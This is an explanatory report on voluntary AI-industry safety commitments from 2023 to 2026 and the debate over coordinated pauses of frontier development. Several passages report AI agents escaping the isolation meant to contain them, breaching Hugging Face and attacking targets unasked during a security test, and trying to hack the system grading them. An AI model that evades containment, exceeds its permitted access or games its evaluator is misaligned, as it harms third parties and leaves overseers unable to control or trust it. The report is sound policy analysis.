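# Whether voluntary industry forums coordinate AI safety thresholds and pauses

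## The forums and what their members promised

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made a series of joint promises about safety. None of these promises is law, though governments asked for some of them. The companies also founded a standing organisation, and by late 2026 three of the companies were planning another. Observers disagree about whether these arrangements have brought the companies' safety thresholds into line with each other, and about whether they give any company good reason to believe that its rivals would pause if it did.

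### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI close behind. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model. Deployment is putting the finished model to use, usually by selling access to it.

Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop.

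Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, for example, set a threshold at a model that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company was supposed to hold back only if it could not do that. The threshold is written in ordinary English, so somebody has to decide whether a given set of test results amounts to "significant" help.

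A pause is a halt in training, testing or release. It is unilateral if one developer halts alone, and joint if two or more competitors halt, each on condition that the others do too. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A joint pause needs mutual assurance, meaning each developer has good reason to believe the others will keep the shared promise. One way to get it is verification, in which someone other than the developer checks that the developer is doing what it promised.

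### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect unreleased weights, to reward outsiders who report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. More broadly, they promised to share information about risks, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with large social problems.

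The list contains no capability threshold, no circumstance in which a company must stop, and no penalty clause. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might in principle pursue a US company that breaks this public promise or any later pledge described below. But that power comes from general consumer law, which is not well suited to deciding whether a red-teaming exercise was good enough.

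One of the eight commitments, on information sharing, did lead to an institution. The companies agreed to set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards, and one existed five days later.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a commitment to keeping them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The Forum is a non-profit under the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Its member companies fund it, and their representatives sit on its board.

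The Frontier Model Forum's stated mandates, as Longterm Wiki summarises them, are to identify best practices and standards for frontier safety and security, advance scientific research on safety, and help information move between industry, government, academia and civil society. In practice, a small staff runs expert workshops and publishes briefs and technical reports on what a safety framework should contain, how to test a model for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and how an outside assessment might work. The founding companies and philanthropic donors also created an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, announced in October 2023. Since March 2025, the members have had an agreement to share certain information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other.

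Press coverage at the founding treated the Forum as an attempt at self-regulation. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it a "self-regulatory AI industry club" and was openly sceptical that this would go well. "Club" is about right, but "self-regulatory" overstates the Forum's power, because a regulator can compel compliance. The Forum can recommend practices, but its members don't have to follow them. It cannot set binding thresholds, enter members' premises, demand their test results, fine them or order a halt.

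A trade body can still help companies coordinate. Companies that define "dangerous biological capability" in quite different ways will struggle to agree on anything about it, and a trade body can narrow the difference by bringing their specialists together. But any agreement the specialists reach takes effect only when each company writes it into its own framework.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

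The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come much closer to addressing pauses. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit they co-hosted in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) later joined, bringing the total to twenty. The signatories come from North America, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, whereas American companies dominate the other arrangements.

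In the opening passage, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the only promise with a deadline, and some signatories missed it. The passage also restates most of the 2023 White House list and allows each company to change its approach as the science changes, provided it explains the change publicly.

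Eight numbered paragraphs follow, and the first five deal with risk.

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. They should also consider outside evaluations as appropriate.

Under Paragraph II, each company is to set out the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are to them. It should define those thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would count as intolerable. Under a footnote, a company may define a threshold by what the model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as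 it is possible to tell whether the model has crossed it.

Paragraph III requires the company to describe how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risks within those thresholds.

Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company must have an explicit process for that case, and may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk that low, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Paragraph V also commits them to keep investing in these measures and to contribute to emerging best practice.

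The last three paragraphs concern accountability and openness. The companies agree in paragraph VI to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the earlier promises. In paragraph VII they agree to be open about how they carry out those promises, except where openness would raise risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors such as their home governments. Paragraph VIII requires each company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging its models and its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

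Taken at face value, paragraph IV is a remarkable promise for twenty competing companies to have signed. It commits each company to pause even if its rivals carry on, because it makes no exception for that case.

The Seoul promise leaves much to the judgment of the company making it. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that can guide a trained biologist, but not a novice, through making a dangerous pathogen. The first developer has set its threshold at help to trained biologists, and the second at help to novices. If neither can find a safeguard that works, the first must stop while the second may release its model, and both have kept the promise. Companies with the same threshold could also act differently, because each judges for itself whether its model has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. A company can also change its threshold if it says so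 publicly and gives reasons. The text does not explicitly rule out a competitor clause, a term in a company's own framework that lets it relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done, although such a clause is hard to reconcile with the plain words of paragraph IV.

The governments that announced the commitments created no means of enforcing them. The text provides no secretariat to receive reports, no complaints procedure, and no consequence for a company that publishes nothing. A signatory that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment, perhaps questions from its home government, and possibly the consumer-law problem mentioned above.

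### The White House accord of September 2026

President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others depend on. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both joined the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

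The document is a page of text with a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its terms almost in full. Each company is to put in place four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
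- an internal team with the authority to make sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company acts on them.

Recent incidents prompted the wording about hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond the environments meant to contain them (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Much of the rest described existing practice. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already had several of the measures in place, and that the measures had not always worked. It gives the example of the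 OpenAI model behind a breach of the software-sharing site Hugging Face, which had got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. The accord is firmer on outside checks, because it requires each company to engage an external auditor, whereas the Seoul commitments only call for an explanation of how outsiders are involved, if they are. But the accord is weaker on stopping, because none of its four layers includes a threshold and no finding by the auditor obliges a company to halt anything. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board. That may well improve how the company runs itself, but it doesn't give rivals the information they would need before agreeing to stop as well.

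The signatories' premise, in the accord's words, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Their only joint commitment is to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings could produce common thresholds, but the reported text includes no timetable for them and no way to settle disagreements.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, and reported two different views of the accord. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks,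 who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which seems to treat the matter as more settled.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At the time, three of the accord's signatories were working on a more ambitious scheme modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a private body funded by brokers, but it can write rules, examine firms, fine them and expel them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

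The idea of a FINRA for AI spread quickly in 2026. According to a Lawfare contributor who had proposed such a body in April, Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the industry would fund a standards body under federal oversight, and a board of independent technical experts would review models. The body would also work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both praised Hassabis's proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar government proposal.

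The government then stepped back. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the American technology site The Information. According to that summary, the White House had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it publicly. (Both men signed the accord a few days after the report appeared.) Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree within the industry before the government did anything more. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with the other two, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. By 24 September, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch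 by the end of the year or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December 2026.

According to the plans 李 reports, the Standards Authority would support third-party testing before a model is deployed, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The last task could matter a good deal, because most of the leeway in the Seoul text comes from words that each signatory interprets for itself, and a common interpretation would remove some of that leeway.

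The working group had not decided whether the new body should run tests itself or leave that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office in the US Commerce Department that already tests some models. It also had not decided who would be a member. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, although the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that the founders would use the standards to keep competitors out.

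Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, observes that nobody has set out the body's enforcement powers. FINRA's threats work because brokers cannot leave it and keep trading. As far as anyone has said, a developer that dislikes a Standards Authority ruling could resign and still train models. 李 relays a comment to The Information from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

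### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest arrangement is also the most general. In September 2026, King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, ran further confidential talks and published the outcome on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the outcome as ten values, which call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, for "prudence at the frontier", and for humans to stay accountable. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this accountability applies above all to the decisions with the greatest consequences.

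It is not clear that anyone has signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those who "contributed to the development" of the principles, and quotes an OpenAI executive who welcomes them. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reports that the companies put their names to the principles. Either way, they are voluntary and carry no penalties, and the foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. According to Thesis9, the principles' practical value is that critics may later quote them back at the companies. "Prudence at the frontier" could be a reason to pause or to test for another month, and the announcement does not make clear which.

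### The arrangements compared

Only the Seoul signatories have promised to stop in any circumstances, and each of them promised it separately.

| Arrangement | Common thresholds? | Outside checks? | Joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | No | In part: outside experts take part in red-teaming before release | No |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | No; it publishes guidance, and members set their own | No power to inspect members | No |
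| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | No; each company sets its own | Encouraged "as appropriate", not required | No; each company promises to stop alone if it cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No; regular meetings on standards might produce some | Yes; an external auditor for each company, reporting to that company's board | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Possibly; common safety and testing standards are the aim | Planned: third-party testing and accredited auditors | None reported |
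| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | None announced | None announced | None announced |

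## Four views of what the forums achieve

People who follow the industry disagree about what these commitments achieve. Some think voluntary coordination gradually raises standards as companies copy and compete with each other. Others think promises achieve almost nothing without penalties for breaking them. Many people inside the companies believe that developers would slow down together if they could check on each other and had government backing. And some object to rivals jointly setting their industry's pace, whether or not they could do it.

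The camps overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is both the best-known defender of gradual improvement and the industry's leading advocate of slowing down by agreement. Some of those who trust company promises least also want more caution than Amodei does.

### Companies pull each other upward

The case for gradual improvement is that companies can share good practice, which is part of the Frontier Model Forum's stated purpose, without having to trust one another. If a Forum workshop produces a better test for dangerous biological knowledge, a member can start using it the next week, without a treaty and without knowing what its rivals are doing. After a few years of this, companies should at least mean roughly the same thing when they call a model dangerous.

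Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses what he calls the "Race to the Top" to explain why a company would take precautions that nobody can force it to take. He argues that Anthropic can reduce the risk from everyone's models by being careful in public. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

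Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few do, he says, the other companies almost always "become much more interested" in it. Good researchers are scarce, so a company that keeps losing them because it refuses to admit outside testers, for example, has a commercial reason to admit some. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it requires no agreement, which he thinks is why people underestimate it.

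In September 2026 Anthropic committed, on its own, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Later that month six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for an external auditor at each of them. Amodei cites the accord as advocating similar steps across the industry. An auditor who reports to the company's board is a much weaker check than an embedded evaluator, but someone who believes in gradual improvement would still count it as progress.

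State law may be another example. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) urged Congress to build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and to require companies to publish their safety frameworks. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such documents two years earlier. One would expect this order of events if voluntary practice gradually turns into rules, though it doesn't prove that the promise led to the laws.

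Amodei's November essay also listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it was moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards work. It had also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

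The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) notes that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 Amodei himself recommends, and attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the two-week period an experiment that may get longer. If the race to the top works as he describes, it matters most that a leading company has gone first and that its rivals now have a figure to match or beat.

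He admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company at the front of the field has more influence on the others, but staying there also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage this for six years, and he believes its record vindicates the approach overall. He cites occasions when it gave up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. But he doesn't think the approach is sufficient, and he mostly calls for legislation in the same essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the essay as a warning that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself.

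### Promises without penalties bind nobody

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of tech executives, thinks that Amodei's own plans fail by that standard. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replies to Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September. Karpf does believe that Amodei means what he says, and he agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom.

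Karpf objects to relying on any executive's good intentions when there is so much money to be made by acting against them. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf observed that Amodei was worried about the technology but "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argued more generally that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". It follows that the company will revise its commitments when they get in its way, and that the public should read them with this in mind.

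Karpf applies the argument to embedded evaluators, the most demanding measure Anthropic had offered. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it, and that banks take them seriously because fines may follow. He asks who would pay the evaluators without that threat, and how much. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will come from the same funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth of it while doing similar work beside Anthropic's staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there sooner or later. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

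Karpf is less fair to Amodei on legislation. He writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei's September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies, and by the end of November Amodei was asking Congress for much more. That doesn't answer Karpf's complaint about who writes the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei favours regulation that would oblige everyone else to do what Anthropic already does. He would rather the government used the powers it has, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

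Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, goes further and doubts Anthropic's sincerity. When Anthropic said in June that it would be willing to pause if others did, Marcus called this a rhetorical play ahead of the share sale. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take". Anthropic risks little by making an offer that depends on rivals who have shown no sign of accepting it, but that would be equally true if the offer were honest, so this alone doesn't settle what Anthropic intends.

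Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the race to the top would not be good enough even if it worked exactly as Amodei says and every company caught up with Anthropic. He considers Anthropic's "top" to be "still woefully inadequate" for systems more capable than today's. Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pressures its rivals to do the same. In his view, a small improvement in everyone's safety practices does not make up for getting there sooner. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company in second place can still push others somewhat toward better safety practices, which weakens the case for being in front.

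Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit in there, so they may praise whatever Anthropic is proud of and give rivals a false idea of what researchers care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes puts safety before money, even at a cost, and sometimes doesn't.

No one could base a pause on that record. A rival deciding whether to stop needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, when it may have more to lose. Mowshowitz wants binding federal rules, with states free to go further and companies still liable in court for harm they cause. Even OpenAI, in its June blueprint, wrote that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and asked for enforceable consequences for companies that fail to meet their safety obligations.

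### Developers would slow down together if they could check one another

Many people who build frontier models describe their position as a trap. They might be willing to slow down if others did too, but slowing down alone would give the lead to whoever carried on. If that is right, developers lack assurance that their competitors would also slow down, and a purely voluntary forum is a first attempt at solving a problem that needs better tools and government help.

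Anthropic has made the most explicit offer to slow down or pause. The Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Most of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's own software. Favaro and Clark worried that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results, and thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

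The word "expect" makes Anthropic's June statement a forecast of its own behaviour, which is easier to abandon than a promise. A Lawfare contributor read it more strongly, as a market-leading company saying it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products. Unlike Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop alone, the June statement takes effect only if others join in, but it could apply to the speed of the whole field well before any model crossed a threshold.

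Favaro and Clark wrote that a joint pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide in advance what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges disputes. Companies would be tempted to cheat, since one that secretly kept going could take the lead, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Arms-control treaties show that rivals can build such arrangements, but those took decades. One company could pause immediately, but in the Institute's view that would mostly change who was in the lead.

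None of these mechanisms existed when Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that nobody else had agreed to the proposal.

The following month, people at the other companies showed some interest, though only as individuals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

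The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, and they could sign without agreeing on whether or when to use it. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would buy much-needed time but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps create common knowledge, which means that everyone has the same worry, knows that the others have it, and knows that the others know this too. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

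OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that this changed the discussion of the July statement because many people became much more alarmed about how closely companies were supervising their own models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the incident as one of two reasons he now wanted to slow the growth of capabilities. The agents had attacked targets without being asked to and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI's growing role in building AI had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer.

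Amodei had not always thought slowing down was sensible. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he says, it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were then so limited that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

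Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it is following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are "legally challenging", he writes, and need government support.
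3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic was able to take the first step alone. A voluntary forum might be useful for the second step, for which Amodei says the companies need the state.

In his November essay, he proposed five elements for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days is one way to set the speed limit. If each new model can be put to work on the next one immediately, the gaps between generations may keep shrinking. A compulsory wait sets a minimum gap, however capable the model is.

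Amodei's position is narrower than the Anthropic Institute's offer might suggest. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. By pacing, he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm this. The Institute wanted a temporary pause to be an option. The two positions are compatible, since the Institute spoke of slowing down *or* pausing, but a rival could reasonably want to know which Anthropic had in mind.

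OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In June it said that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left "to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Governments would need to know how fast AI was advancing to decide well, so OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Without them, it argued, companies would feel more pressure to compete and find it harder to tell when they needed new safeguards.

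However, the blueprint would not let the Center stop anything. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation before release. The Center could then recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to go ahead. If the Center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That would give governments more information about the pace than control over it. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, sounds more restrictive. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", along with shared safety standards.

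The leaders who favour coordination also disagree about what kind of body should oversee it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model's release from the start. Demis Hassabis wanted his FINRA-style body, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman preferred a US-led version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Two companies that say they support coordination are not agreeing to the same thing if one expects to be able to ignore the oversight body and the other expects it to block its products.

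### Rivals should not set the pace

In most industries, if the leading firms agreed to improve their products more slowly, people would call it a cartel. Critics of pacing see no good reason to treat AI companies differently, and they distrust the companies' motives.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized Anthropic after its June offer. He wrote that the company compares its technology to nuclear weapons, warns that self-improving AI could end humanity, and then keeps racing. He added, "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you." On this view, Anthropic could simply stop if it believed its own warnings.

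Surprisingly, Sacks and Karpf both judge Amodei's fears by what his company does. Their inference depends on whether it would help for one company to stop on its own. If the Anthropic Institute is right that a unilateral pause mainly changes which developer is ahead, a frightened developer and a cynical one might behave in much the same way.

Other critics look at who would gain from the rules. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that "frontier" in Amodei's usage "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". He noted that the September essay conveniently followed a week of alarming statements from Anthropic's own researchers, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with it. He considers it a bad sign when market leaders all endorse the same restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argued that Amodei's doomsday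 fears would conveniently crush his competition, and that a man with so large a stake in the AI race should not dominate the debate on how to regulate it.

Economists use the term regulatory capture for the danger that an industry's leading firms will come to shape the rules meant to restrain them. This can happen without bad faith. Audits, embedded evaluators and risk assessments cost money whatever a company's size, and Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams. A start-up would have to hire them before it could compete. The planned Standards Authority has prompted the same worry.

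The companies answer that the rules would cover only a handful of developers. OpenAI's blueprint says that a federal framework should not put unnecessary barriers in front of start-ups or lock today's industry structure into law. Narrow rules protect a small firm that builds products on someone else's model. They do less for a firm that hopes to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

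In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' appeal for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". They set out how to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership, but reject the idea that the companies need special permission to hold them. They are closer to Karpf than to Sacks, because they want a stronger government role, while Sacks mocks the companies for asking for one.

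A separate argument, about China, holds even if American developers have good motives. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the lead passes to developers under an authoritarian government, and nobody in the United States can control their pace. Anthropic accepts this reasoning. Favaro and Clark warned that a slowdown which let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the obstacles as reasons the race cannot slow down, and calls Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

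Amodei's response is to slow China through tight export controls on advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also wants safety talks with China, and he has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year. If Huang's side prevails and more chips reach China, a slowdown among American developers becomes riskier.

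The Trump administration's position fully matches none of these critics' views. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, Stanton reports, and congressional Republicans have followed his lead. Yet his officials left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards, and he signed the September accord himself. The administration seems content for rivals to agree on how to test their models, but it has not endorsed an agreement to build them more slowly. Such an agreement would be hard to reconcile with the accord's premise that each company is responsible for its own technology.

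Accounts differ on how isolated Amodei is. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and Brockman echoed his concerns in their own essay within hours. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have also joined the calls for legislation. The agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI may be the critics' best evidence, because it could reflect the interests the two companies share as incumbents, though it could also mean that they see a common danger despite being rivals.

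### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth running for faster medical progress. Much of it, though, turns on matters of fact:

- Have developers' capability thresholds moved closer together, and at what level? The race to the top should produce convergence upward. Mowshowitz could grant the convergence and still think the level far too low.
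- Did companies do anything costly because they had signed, which they would not have done anyway? If they did, Karpf is too pessimistic about unenforced promises.
- Can anyone outside a developer tell whether it has kept its word, or even whether it has stopped training? Anthropic's offer to pause has no practical force until somebody can.
- If its rivals did stop, would a developer gain more by stopping too or by carrying on in secret? The answer depends partly on how far behind the nearest competitor is, including in China.
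- Does competition law prevent developers from agreeing to slow down? Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination need government help, while Hanley and Rao regard the request for an exemption as a pretext.
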